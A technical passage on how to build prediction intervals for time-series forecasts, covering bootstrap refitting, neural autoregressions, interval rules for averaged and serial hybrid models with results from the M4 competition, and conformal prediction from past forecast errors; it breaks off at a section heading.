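1. Fit the model to the observed series, keep the centred residuals, and compute the point forecast for horizon h as the mean of many simulated paths.
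2. Pick p consecutive observations at random as a starting point. Run the fitted model forward from them with resampled shocks until the simulated history is as long as the real one.
3. Fit the model again, this time to the simulated history.
4. Replace the last p values of the simulated history with the last p observed values.
5. From those values, run the original fitted model h steps ahead with fresh shocks. This gives a simulated outcome.
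6. From the same values, compute the refitted model's point forecast, again as the mean of many paths. This gives a simulated forecast.
7. Record the simulated outcome minus the simulated forecast.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 about 1,000 times. Add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded errors to the point forecast from step 1 to get the limits of the 95% interval.

Suppose the original fit is y_t = 0.6y_{t−1} + ε_t, the last observed value is 10, and one refit gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the next shock is +1, the simulated outcome is 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7 and the simulated forecast is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The recorded error is 2, of which 1 comes from the shock and 1 from the error in the coefficient. A plug-in simulation would include only the shock.

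Every simulated history has to end at the observed values because the forecaster wants to know how wrong the model may be from the series' present position. In this example, if a history ended at 1 instead of 10, the same wrong coefficient would add an error of only 0.1. The model is refitted before the observed values are inserted, so they don't affect the new coefficients.

Politis and Wu (2023), in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, trace the history of this step. In 1990, Thombs and Schucany simulated linear autoregressions backwards from the last observations, so that every simulated series ended with the observed values. A nonlinear model may be impossible to simulate backwards. Pascual and colleagues (2004) simulated linear autoregressions forwards and then fixed the last values to the observed ones. Pan and Politis (2016) applied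 the forward method to nonlinear models, but only for forecasts one step ahead.

For the random walk with drift, the recorded error is the sum of h future shocks minus h times the error in the refitted drift. Its variance matches the exact correction in the section on ARIMA formulas, so the refits produce the extra 35% of width without the need for a formula.

The two repairs can also be combined. The simulation then draws all its shocks from the predictive residuals, including the shocks that generate the histories.

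### A test on seven nonlinear models

Wu and Politis tested the repairs on artificial series from seven nonlinear models. Models 1 and 2 follow one linear rule when the last value is above zero and another when it is not. Model 3 does the same, but the size of its shocks depends on the last value. The other four use logarithms. Wu and Politis gave the fitting routine the correct formula and number of lags, so it had to estimate only the constants. For each model, they generated 5,000 series of 50, 100 and 400 observations and computed 95% intervals one to five steps ahead.

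The table shows percent coverage five steps ahead with 50 observations. The last column is for paths simulated from the true model with its true constants.

| Model | Plug-in | Predictive residuals only | Refitting only | Both repairs | True model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| 2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
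| 5 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| 7 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Average | 91.0 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 94.8 |

Across all seven models and five horizons, intervals simulated from the true model covered between 94.3% and 95.3% of outcomes. Each figure for a single model has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Simulating paths and taking percentiles therefore works well, and the undercoverage comes from the fitted model and its residuals.

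On average, each repair alone added about 1.5 percentage points of coverage and the two together added 2.7, so they mostly correct different errors. The repaired intervals from 50 observations also had higher coverage than the plug-in intervals from 100, which averaged 92.9%. With 400 observations, the plug-in intervals already averaged 94.3%, and the repairs raised this only to 94.6%.

Model 6 reached only 90.4% after both repairs. Its formula is X_t = log(10 + 5e^{0.9X_{t−1}}) + ε_t, and Wu and Politis suggest that the constant 10 is the problem because it is hard to estimate. Another likely cause is that simulated shocks fade too fast. The series fluctuates around 16, where the 10 is negligible and the model is almost exactly a linear autoregression with coefficient 0.9. In short series, estimates of such a coefficient tend to be too low, by about 0.07 with 50 observations according to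 a standard approximation. Refitting can't fully correct this, because the histories and simulated outcomes come from a model whose coefficient is already too low.

### The cost in width

Here are the average widths of the intervals five steps ahead, again with 50 observations.

| Model | Plug-in | Both repairs | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.87 | 5.26 | 5.09 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 9.03 | 5.65 |
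| 3 | 1.84 | 3.44 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 4.27 | 4.49 | 4.34 |
| 5 | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.45 |
| 6 | 6.34 | 7.72 | 7.23 |
| 7 | 4.60 | 5.54 | 4.94 |

For four of the seven models, the repaired intervals were within 7% of the true model's in width. For Model 2 they were 60% wider and still covered slightly less. Model 2 has three coefficients for values at or below zero, and a history of 50 observations may contain few such values. Some refits probably had coefficients so large that their forecasts grew at every step, which would explain why most of the excess width is at longer horizons. One step ahead, the repaired interval was 18% wider than the true model's. With 100 observations, the excess five steps ahead was 3%.

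These figures leave out the worst cases because Wu and Politis reran the simulation when an estimated model was close to non-stationary and gave abnormally large or small predictions. A forecaster with one real series can't do that.

For Model 3, the repairs raised coverage by one percentage point and width by 87%, which probably made the interval score worse. At the 95% level, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance of any miss from the interval, so the extra width of 1.60 is offset only if the average miss distance over all forecasts falls by at least 0.04. The plug-in intervals missed 7% of the time, so their misses would have to lie on average at least 0.57 beyond the limit, which is very far for an interval 1.84 wide. Centring the interval on the median of the paths instead of the mean reduced the repaired width to 2.68 with the same coverage.

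### Conditions on the series and the model

Wu defines a pertinent interval by three conditions. The distribution of the simulated shocks must approach that of the real ones. The estimation error in the refits, suitably scaled, must have the same distribution as the error in the original fit. The shocks and the estimation error must also be independent in the simulation, as they are in reality. This standard is stricter than correct coverage in very long series, which plug-in intervals also achieve.

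Wu and Politis prove that their intervals meet the standard if the formula and the number of lags are correct, the shocks are independent, and the series is stationary, meaning its behaviour does not change over time. They ensure stationarity by assuming that the size of the model's prediction never exceeds a constant plus a fixed fraction, below 1, of the largest recent value. Random walks and series with trends fail this condition, so a forecaster has to difference them or remove the trend first.

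The refits show only errors that vary from one simulated history to the next. If the true curve has a sharp peak and the fitted curve flattens it, the simulated histories come from the flattened curve, which the refits can reproduce easily, so the recorded errors hardly include the flattening. Politis and Wu met this problem with kernel regression, whose averaging smooths out peaks. They found that forecasts more than one step ahead need a bias correction, and their method can use one amount of smoothing for the curve that generates the histories and another for the refits. The recorded errors also leave out the effect of a lag missing from the model, because no simulated history contains it.

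### Refitting neural networks

Wu applied the refitting method to networks with several hidden layers, using 1,000 refits for each interval. The theory requires fewer weights than observations, so short series allow only small networks. A network with two hidden layers of four nodes has 37 weights if it takes two lags as inputs, and 69 if it takes ten. The theory also requires the network's estimation error to settle into a fixed distribution as the series grows. Wu assumes this because nobody has proved it directly for networks trained on time series.

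On simulated series, refitting helped a little. One step ahead, with one lag and 50 observations, it raised the coverage of 95% intervals from 92.7% to 94.1%. With five lags and 200 observations, it raised coverage from 87.7% to 89.5% and the average width from 4.05 to 4.36. Given the size of the forecast errors, the intervals needed a width of about 5.1, so refitting closed less than a third of the gap in width.

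The networks' forecasts in the five-lag case were also poor. Each value is the sine of the sum of the last five values, plus a standard normal shock, and the series has a long-run variance of about 1.5. Always predicting the long-run mean would therefore give a mean squared error of about 1.5, while the network's was 1.71. A constant-width interval around the mean would have been more useful than any interval around the network's forecast.

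On the seven M4 series from the previous section, refitting raised coverage in every setting but never to 95%.

| Lags | Observations in the fitting window | Plug-in coverage | Coverage after refitting | Increase in average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 21% |
| 5 | 50 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 52% |
| 10 | 50 | 76.5% | 80.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 100 | 88.9% | 89.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 100 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 25% |
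| 10 | 100 | 51.0% | 62.4% | 30% |

The increases in width are rough, because Wu averaged the widths across series in their original units, so the series with the largest values dominate the average. The coverage figures don't have this problem. With ten lags and 100 observations, more than a third of outcomes still fell outside the repaired intervals.

One reason is that Wu's refits use ordinary residuals. If overfitting has shrunk the residuals, the simulated histories contain too little noise, and the refits look more accurate than the real fit was. In linear regression, the estimation error is exactly proportional to the size of the shocks, so the effect is easy to calculate. For the example with 41 weights and 106 rows, the coverage of a one-step 95% interval would be:

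| Source of the shocks | Without refitting | With refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residuals | 81% | 88% |
| Predictive residuals | 97% | 99% |

For a one-step forecast from a model with this many weights, predictive residuals help more than refitting. Using both makes the interval too wide, because a predictive residual already contains estimation error and the refits add it again. This double counting is small for models with few constants, such as those in the seven-model experiment, where both repairs together worked best, but it could be large for networks. Wu did not test predictive residuals with networks, although with a window of 100 observations they would need at most 100 fits on top of the 1,000 refits.

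Wu also left out the choice of the number of lags, reporting results for one, five and ten instead. In practice, a forecaster would have to choose the number from the data. The software could repeat that choice on every simulated history, which would take further computing time.

### What refitting costs

Refitting a model 1,000 times takes little computation if it has only a few constants. Each refit of *nnetar* trains 20 networks, so one interval for the lynx series requires 20,000. The refitted models' point forecasts add more computation, because simulating a thousand 20-year paths from each refit takes 400 million network evaluations in all. Predictive residuals require training 2,120 networks if the forecaster deletes the 106 rows one at a time, or 200 with ten-fold cross-validation. *nnetar* has no option for refitting to simulated histories, so users have to write that loop themselves.

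Testing the method multiplies the computation again. Wu and Politis needed five million refits for each combination of model and series length, and spread the work over 30 processors. Wu's rolling-origin test took about 1,000 refits at each of 200 to 300 origins, for seven series, three lag counts and two window lengths, or roughly ten million networks in all. Wu ran the work on a shared computing network and halved the refits to 500 for the longest simulated series with ten lags. The refits can run in parallel, but Wu describes the memory load as heavy.

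### Estimating the whole distribution instead

In their 2025 paper on regression, Wu and Politis widen the intervals without refits. They choose a grid of values across the range of the outcome and, for each value, train a network to estimate the probability that the outcome is at or below it, given the inputs. Because the networks are separate, the estimated probabilities may fall where they should rise as the grid value increases, so a correction step puts them in order. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the largest grid value with an estimated probability of at most 2.5%, and the upper limit is the smallest with at least 97.5%.

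Suppose the grid for a bakery's sales has a value every 5 loaves, and the networks estimate a 2% chance of selling at most 80 loaves, 6% for 85, 94% for 115 and 98% for 120. The interval is 80 to 120, with an estimated coverage of 96%. Rounding the limits outwards to the grid gives a small margin against estimation error. A wider version also corrects probabilities that are out of order, in the direction that moves each limit outwards.

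The margin depends partly on the grid spacing, which the forecaster chooses. A finer grid makes the margin smaller even if the networks are no more accurate. The paper shows that coverage can reach the nominal level in a finite sample if the networks are as good as possible and the grid meets certain conditions, but Wu and Politis call that guarantee hardly achievable in practice. They also prove that coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows.

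The method lets the spread of outcomes depend on the inputs, unlike a simulation with one shock size. If the inputs include whether there is a market nearby, the networks can learn a wider interval for the bakery's market days. A grid of 50 values requires 50 networks, or 51 if the interval is centred on the mean, and they can train in parallel. Wu and Politis developed the method for regression. A forecaster could use past values as the inputs, but would need a separate set of networks for each horizon and would get an interval at each horizon rather than sample paths.

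## How should a hybrid forecast get its interval?

The method depends on whether the hybrid combines the forecasts of several models (averaged) or fits one model to the residuals of another (serial).

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) write in *Forecast combinations* that forecasts are usually averaged to reduce the risk of relying on a single "best" forecast. The documentation of Hyndman's forecast package compares a plain average of ETS and ARIMA with its two components on the M3 series. Measured by average absolute error divided by the error of a naive forecast on the fitting data, the average scored 1.40, ETS 1.43 and ARIMA 1.45. Hyndman recommends the average to people who want only point forecasts, but it is less obvious how to combine the intervals.

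### Three rules for an averaged forecast

Suppose an ETS model forecasts that a bakery will sell 100 loaves and an ARIMA model forecasts 120. Both forecast distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 10, so the two 95% intervals run from about 80 to 120 and from about 100 to 140. The hybrid's point forecast is 110. Its interval could follow any of three rules:

- Widest limits: take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, which gives 80 to 140.
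- Averaged limits: average the two lower limits and the two upper limits, which gives 90 to 130.
- Pool: simulate the same number of paths from each model, put them all together and take percentiles, which gives 84 to 136.

With equal weights, the pool's variance is the average of the two models' variances plus a quarter of the squared gap between their means. Here that is 100 + 20²/4 = 200, so the standard deviation is 14.1 instead of 10. Averaging the limits ignores the gap between the means, so that interval is 39 loaves wide whether the two forecasts are 2 loaves apart or 50.

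If one of the two models is right and each is equally likely to be, we can calculate how often each interval would contain the outcome.

| Rule | 80% interval | Coverage | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest limits | 87 to 133 | 90% | 80 to 140 | 97.5% |
| Averaged limits | 97 to 123 | 60% | 90 to 130 | 83% |
| Pool | 92 to 128 | 80% | 84 to 136 | 95% |

Each path in a pool comes entirely from one model, so a forecaster can still add up the values along each path and use the totals to get a range for total sales. A pool also makes unequal weights easy to apply, since a model with weight 0.7 supplies 70% of the paths.

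### Does disagreement mean more uncertainty?

The pool does better in the table because the table is calculated as if one model were right. In practice both are usually wrong, and the outcome often falls between their forecasts, which is why averaging improves point forecasts. The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the average of the two models' squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. Pooling adds that same quarter of the squared gap to the variance.

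Whether the pool is too wide therefore depends on the component intervals. Suppose the two forecasts are always 10 loaves apart, each model's predictive distribution has a standard deviation of 10, and the errors of the averaged forecast are normal. The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals when the actual standard deviation of each model's errors is 10 and when it is 12.5.

| Interval | Stated size correct | Errors 25% larger than stated |
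|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 95% | 88% |
| Averaged limits | 98% | 91% |
| Pool | 99% | 94% |
| Widest limits | over 99% | 97% |

When the component intervals are accurate, all three rules give intervals that are too wide, and averaging the limits gives the least excess width. When the component intervals are too narrow, the pool comes closest to 95% coverage, because the disagreement between the models adds some of the missing width. The second case looks more like ordinary practice, given that 95% ETS and ARIMA intervals covered 90% and 88% of outcomes on M3. The pool's good coverage is partly luck, though, because the gap between two models may not be as large as the error their intervals leave out.

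### Ellis's tests of the widest limits

Ellis doubted that averaging limits would help when the original intervals were already too narrow, so he built the widest-limits rule into an R function. He says he would rather see 83% of outcomes inside an 80% interval than 77%. According to Free Range Stats, when the rule was applied to ETS and ARIMA on the M3 series, the 80% intervals covered 83% of outcomes and the 95% intervals covered 94%. When the component intervals came from simulated paths with resampled residuals, coverage was 80% and 92%, respectively.

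Part of this gain is automatic, because the combined interval contains both component intervals and so can't have lower coverage than either. Ellis didn't publish widths or interval scores, so the test doesn't show whether the extra coverage was worth the extra width.

The rule's coverage was too high at 80% and slightly too low at 95% because of how it widens intervals. If two intervals are equally wide, taking the widest limits adds the distance between their centres to the width, and this distance is the same at every nominal level. This widens the 80% interval by a larger proportion than the 95% interval, whereas the ETS intervals on M3 needed proportionally more widening at 95%.

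Ellis then repeated the test on M1, M3 and the tourism series and split the results by type of data. For seasonal series, the combined 95% intervals had good coverage, better than either component's. The combined 80% intervals covered too many outcomes on seasonal series in M3 and tourism, but not in M1. On non-seasonal series, the combined intervals still covered too few outcomes at both levels.

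The rule probably fails on non-seasonal series because it widens the interval only where the models disagree. Two models fitted to the same 20 yearly values can project the same trend and both miss when it ends. Ellis recommends the rule for 95% intervals, and for 80% intervals on quarterly and yearly data, but finds it too cautious for 80% intervals on monthly or more frequent data. He recommends it for yearly series because the alternatives are worse, although its coverage there is still too low.

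### One bad model

Ellis also quotes the objection to the widest-limits rule that "you only need one bad model, and the prediction intervals are screwed." Free Range Stats' *forecastHybrid 0.3.0 on CRAN* (2016) describes a similar criticism from Hyndman, who applied the rule to six models of the monthly carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa and found intervals that looked far too wide. Ellis agreed about that case.

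The same objection applies to a pool. Suppose five models forecast 100 and a sixth forecasts 160, all with a standard deviation of 10, and the first five are right.

| Rule | 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Widest limits | 80 to 180 | 97.5% |
| Pool | 81 to 170 | 97% |
| Averaged limits | 90 to 130 | 83% |
| Median of the limits | 80 to 120 | 95% |

The bad model supplies a sixth of the pool's paths, and only 2.5% of the paths can lie above the upper limit, so the limit falls inside the bad model's distribution. Averaging the limits keeps the interval narrow but moves it 10 loaves too high. Taking the median excludes the bad model's limits. One entry in the M4 competition took the median of four models' limits and finished sixth for its intervals. However, the median also excludes a lone model that is right when the others are wrong.

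### The options in forecastHybrid

Ellis's function grew into the R package *forecastHybrid* (Shaub and Ellis, 2026), which combines models from the *forecast* package. Users can choose among eight models and weight them equally, by their errors on the fitting data, or by cross-validation. By default, the package fits six models: ARIMA, ETS, a neural autoregression from *nnetar*, and three others that handle trend or seasonality in different ways.

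The forecastHybrid package offers two rules for the interval. Shaub's *Hybrid forecast* describes them as "extreme", the default, which takes the widest limits, and "mean", which averages the limits. The package's *NEWS* (2026) dates the choice to 2018 and lists no later change to the default up to version 5.1.21, released in January 2026. The package has no option for a pool or for the median of the limits. Shaub warns that the composite intervals have no statistical guarantees.

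In the source code, forecastHybrid applies the weights only to the point forecasts, not to the "mean" or "extreme" intervals. A model with almost no weight after cross-validation can therefore still have a large effect on the interval. Suppose one model forecasts 100 with weight 0.95 and another forecasts 160 with weight 0.05, both with a standard deviation of 10. The hybrid's point forecast is 103. The "mean" option gives a 95% interval from 110 to 150, which doesn't contain that forecast, and the "extreme" option gives 80 to 180.

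*nnetar* simulates paths to get interval limits for a neural autoregression, and forecastHybrid combines these limits with those of the other models. Before version 0.3.0, released in December 2016, forecastHybrid used the neural model for the point forecast but not for the limits. Including the neural limits slows the calculation and can make the interval worse in two ways.

The neural interval may be too narrow because of overfitting. If an ETS model gives 80 to 120 and the network gives 95 to 105, the widest limits are 80 to 120, so the network has no effect on the combined interval. Averaging the limits gives 88 to 112. Pooling the two models' simulated paths would give 84 to 116. If the ETS model is right, the averaged interval covers only 78% of outcomes and the pooled interval covers 90%.

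The network's forecast may also be inaccurate, and the widest limits then stretch to include it. Free Range Stats reports that *nnetar* forecasts are often poor and that adding them often made the combination less accurate. Cross-validated weights should reduce the damage to the point forecast, but they can't reduce the damage to the interval. Ellis often combines only ETS and ARIMA, which avoids both problems.

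### Serial hybrids

The best-known serial hybrid is the one that Zhang proposed in 2003. An ARIMA model captures the linear part of the series and leaves residuals e_t. A neural network then predicts each residual from the previous ones:

e_t = f(e_{t−1}, …, e_{t−q}) + u_t.

The forecast is the ARIMA forecast plus the network's forecast of the residual. The term u_t is the residual of the whole hybrid, the part of the series that neither model explains, and it is the right source of random shocks for the simulation:

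1. Use the network to predict the next ARIMA residual from the latest ones.
2. Draw a shock from the residuals of the whole hybrid and add it. The sum is a simulated ARIMA residual.
3. Compute the ARIMA model's prediction for the next period and add the simulated residual. The result is the simulated value.
4. Pass the simulated value to the ARIMA model and the simulated residual to both models, then repeat to horizon h. Many such paths give the interval, as for a neural autoregression.

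For example, suppose the ARIMA model is a random walk, and a linear rule that predicts each residual as half the previous one stands in for the network. If the last value is 100 and the last residual was 4, the network predicts a residual of 2, so the hybrid forecast is 102. A shock of +6 makes the simulated residual 8 and the simulated value 108. At the next step, the network predicts a residual of 4, so the simulated value is 112 plus a new shock. The first shock therefore affects the path in two ways, because the random walk carries it into every later value and the network carries part of it into later residuals.

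An interval from the ARIMA part alone treats the residuals as independent shocks, while one from the network alone covers only the next residual and does not account for how the random walk adds residuals up. If the shocks u_t have a standard deviation of 10 and all three intervals are centred on the hybrid forecast, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Both parts | ARIMA part only | Coverage | Network part only | Coverage |
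|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.6 | ±22.6 | 98% | ±19.6 | 95% |
| 4 | ±61.4 | ±45.3 | 85% | ±22.6 | 53% |
| 12 | ±126.0 | ±78.4 | 78% | ±22.6 | 28% |

One step ahead, the ARIMA interval is too wide because its shocks still include the part that the network can predict. At longer horizons it is too narrow because successive residuals tend to have the same sign and their effects build up. A real ARIMA model would have captured such a linear pattern, so the errors in interval width are usually smaller in a real hybrid. Their direction depends on the kind of nonlinear pattern that remains.

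With the *forecast* package, R users can fit *nnetar* to the ARIMA residuals, simulate paths of future residuals and supply them to the ARIMA forecast as its future shocks, without writing the whole simulation themselves. The values in each path must stay in order, because shuffling them would destroy the dependence that the network found.

Serial fitting also shrinks the residuals twice. An ARIMA model with three parameters shrinks them only a little, but a network with four lags and two hidden nodes adds 13 weights. In a linear regression with 100 observations, a 95% interval based on the residuals would cover about 94% of new outcomes with three parameters and about 90% with 16. Leaving observations out corrects this only if the forecaster refits both models each time. If the ARIMA model was fitted to the left-out observation, that observation's residual is already too small when the network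 is fitted. For the same reason, a bootstrap that refits to simulated histories has to repeat both stages.

### Results from the M4 competition

The largest test of hybrid intervals is the M4 forecasting competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) lists the evaluation of prediction intervals among the competition's three extensions of earlier ones. The organisers ranked 95% intervals by the interval score, divided by the average change in the series between one period and the same period a season earlier. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* adds that they also published the absolute difference between each method's coverage and 95%, which treats coverage of 92% and 98% alike.

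A hybrid of exponential smoothing and neural networks won, and an average of three simple methods came second. The ETS benchmark finished fourth, according to *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), ahead of most methods that competitors had designed for the competition.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, computed scores (lower is better) for the standard R functions on the 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series.

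| Series | ETS, 80% | ARIMA, 80% | ETS, 95% | ARIMA, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 18.6 | 20.5 | 34.9 | 46.2 |
| Quarterly | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Monthly | 5.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| All | 8.6 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 18.5 |

ARIMA's overall score is 5% worse than ETS's at the 80% level and 23% worse at 95%. Misses are penalized more heavily at 95%, so ARIMA probably had more outcomes far outside its intervals. The yearly scores are poor for both models. If a series were a random walk and the forecaster knew its shock size, the ideal 95% intervals over six steps would score about 10.6 on this scale. Real yearly series aren't random walks, but a score of 34.9 implies heavily penalized misses or very wide intervals.

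Montero-Manso and colleagues' entry, which came second in M4, used an elaborate weighting scheme for its point forecasts but a very simple rule for its intervals. It averaged the 95% limits of three methods: the naive forecast, which repeats the last value; the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last value from the same season; and the theta method, which won M3. The two naive methods are identical for yearly data, so the naive limits had two thirds of the weight there. The naive methods score badly on their own in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but their intervals keep widening with the horizon, like those of a random walk, which may have protected the average against trends that stopped.

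Averaging more models doesn't always improve the interval. Wang and colleagues averaged the limits of all eight of their methods and found no general improvement over the individual models. One of the eight scored 127.7 on yearly series at the 95% level, nearly four times the ETS score, and an equal average gives such a poor model the same weight as the others.

Wang and colleagues did better by choosing the models for each series. They simulated 80,000 series, measured 42 features of each, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and estimated how the features affect each model's interval score. For a new series, they set the models' weights from the estimated scores and drop any model whose weight is below 20% of the largest. The resulting intervals beat every individual model and the plain average at all five levels they tested, from 80% to 99%. Wang and colleagues caution that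 comparing their results with the competition entries isn't quite fair, because their team had access to the test data.

A plain average shows the same weakness on the simulated series of Ebrahim and colleagues. They averaged the forecast percentiles of ETS, ARIMA and theta, which is the averaged-limits rule applied to every percentile. The coverage of the average's 80% intervals was off by an average of 8.9 percentage points per combination of process and series length. That was better than theta (12.7 points) and ETS but worse than ARIMA. Theta failed badly on a process whose seasonal pattern drifts, which made the average fail there too.

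### The winning hybrid

The winning M4 entry fits its exponential smoothing and neural network parts together in a single training procedure, so it is neither an averaged nor a serial hybrid. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) uses exponential smoothing formulas to track the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a network to predict how the series will move relative to them. Each series has its own smoothing parameters, but many series share the network's weights.

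The entry used a separate version of the network to output the lower and upper limits for all horizons at once, without simulating paths. A six-year forecast therefore needs 12 numbers. The network works with logarithms of values divided by the level and the seasonal effect. If the level is 100, the seasonal effect is 1.2 and the network outputs −0.2 and 0.3, the limits are 120e^{−0.2} ≈ 98 and 120e^{0.3} ≈ 162.

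Smyl trained this network directly on the interval score, the measure that the competition used. This training needs no assumption about the distribution of the shocks, and the score penalizes errors from a wrong model as well as errors from random shocks. To limit overfitting, he held out the end of each series and chose the number of training passes that gave the lowest error on it. He then retrained on all the data with that number of passes.

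Smyl also averaged the output of the last four or five training passes and of several runs with different random starts. Averaging the interval limits is reasonable here because the networks differ mostly by chance and were all trained on the interval score.

The intervals were the most accurate in the competition, but outcomes fell below the lower limit somewhat more often than above the upper one. Smyl thinks this bias probably came from training on logarithms.

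This approach needs a large collection of series because the network learns from all of them how wide its limits should be. A bakery with one sales history couldn't train it. It also produces limits without simulating paths, so it can't give a range for total sales over several days unless the forecaster trains another network on the totals.

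## Can past forecast errors be used to correct the coverage?

Smyl's network learned the widths of its M4 intervals from a large collection of series. A forecaster with a single series can learn them from the model's past errors, by forecasting parts of the history that the model has not seen. This requires only forecasts and outcomes, so it works the same way for ARIMA, a neural autoregression and a hybrid. A hybrid's interval comes from the errors of the combined forecast, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide how to combine the component intervals. Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Tales from tails*, point out that for neural networks past errors are often the only way to find the error distribution. They also describe a 2016 study by Barrow and Kourentzes in which the errors of averaged forecasts were closer to normal than those of single models, but still far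 from normal.

### Widths from the errors at each horizon

Williams and Goodman introduced the method in 1971, collecting a model's errors by rolling-origin testing and refitting after each new observation. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, knew of no application since, which he attributed to the tedium of the procedure, and proposed a version that needed less computation. He fitted an exponential smoothing model once and computed the standard deviation of its errors at each horizon on the same data. He replaced the normal multiplier with one from Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with finite variance, at most 1/k² of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean, so k for a 95% interval is √20, or 4.47, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

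On 111 series from M1, Gardner's 95% intervals covered 95.8% of later observations, while intervals with the normal multiplier covered 79.1%. Gardner's coverage was close to 95% partly by luck. Gardner's multiplier of 4.47 would have covered more than 99.99% of outcomes if the errors had been normal and no larger than in the fitting data. The extra width happened to offset the growth in errors after the fitting period, and Gardner warns that it may not do so in other data. For yearly series, the extra width was not enough, and coverage was 83.3%.

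Computers have since made Williams and Goodman's approach easy to compute. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, tested it on simulated series of 120 observations. They fitted each model to a moving window of 30 observations, which gave 90 errors one step ahead and 81 errors ten steps ahead. The limits of the 80% interval are the point forecast plus the 10th and 90th percentiles of the errors at that horizon. The errors keep their signs, so if past forecasts were usually too high, the interval moves down.

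The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals. The shocks are normal throughout.

| True process | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | AR(1) | 78.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 78.3% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | Random walk | 79.6% | 78.2% | 91.6% | 76.3% |
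| AR(1), φ = 0.85 | AR(1), plus one shock standard deviation | 59.5% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 74.1% |

Using past errors gave no advantage when the model was right. It helped most when the forecasts were biased or the model had the wrong long-run behaviour, the two faults that refitting to simulated histories can't detect. Coverage ten steps ahead was still too low in every row. The 81 ten-step errors come from 90 observations, which contain only nine non-overlapping ten-step periods, so the percentiles are rough.

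Lee and Scholtes also forecast nine monthly exchange rates with both an AR(1) and a random walk, because economists disagree about which is right. For one-step-ahead AR(1) forecasts, the 95% intervals from the formula and from past errors both covered 94% of outcomes on average. At longer horizons, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the model and the currency, while coverage with past errors was similar for both models.

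For this method, Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons up to ten steps. They also require a window of fixed length, because errors from a growing window shrink as the parameter estimates improve, so old errors don't represent new ones. A short window leaves more errors for the percentiles but makes the forecast less accurate.

### Split conformal prediction

Percentiles of past errors give the right coverage in long series. Split conformal prediction adds a small adjustment that makes the coverage right in short ones too, under a condition that time series seldom meet. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, describes the steps:

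1. Fit the model to one part of the data and hold back the rest.
2. Forecast each held-out observation and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Set the interval to the new forecast plus and minus that error.

With 99 held-out absolute errors, a 95% interval extends on either side of the forecast by the 95th smallest error, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 23 loaves and the bakery's forecast is 100, the interval runs from 77 to 123.

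The rank comes from treating the new error as one of 100, together with the 99 old ones. If their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is one of the 95 smallest with probability 95%. This argument doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution, so even a poor model gets correct coverage, though its intervals are wide.

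The same argument gives the minimum number of errors needed for a finite interval. With 19 errors, the rank for 95% is 19, so the largest error sets the width. With 18, the rank is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinitely wide. A finite 80% interval needs at least four errors. If the forecaster calculates the two limits separately from signed errors, with a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side, a finite 95% interval needs at least 39.

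The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the forecaster might have collected. The true coverage varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 19 errors the standard deviation is 4.8 points, so a finite interval may still be unreliable.

### Why time series break the guarantee

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution (Pang and Margellos, 2025, *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Errors in a time series usually aren't, because neighbouring errors resemble each other and their typical size changes over time.

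Suppose the bakery's forecast errors had a standard deviation of 5 loaves in the older half of the held-out period and 10 in the recent half, and it is still 10. Split conformal prediction weights all the errors equally and gives a half-width of about 16.5 loaves for a 95% interval. That interval covers only about 90% of future outcomes.

Giving recent errors more weight reduces this problem. *RESCP* (Neglia, Cini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Barber and colleagues in which the weights shrink exponentially with age. If they shrink very fast, only a few errors carry much weight and the interval limits become erratic.

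### Adjusting the miss rate after each outcome

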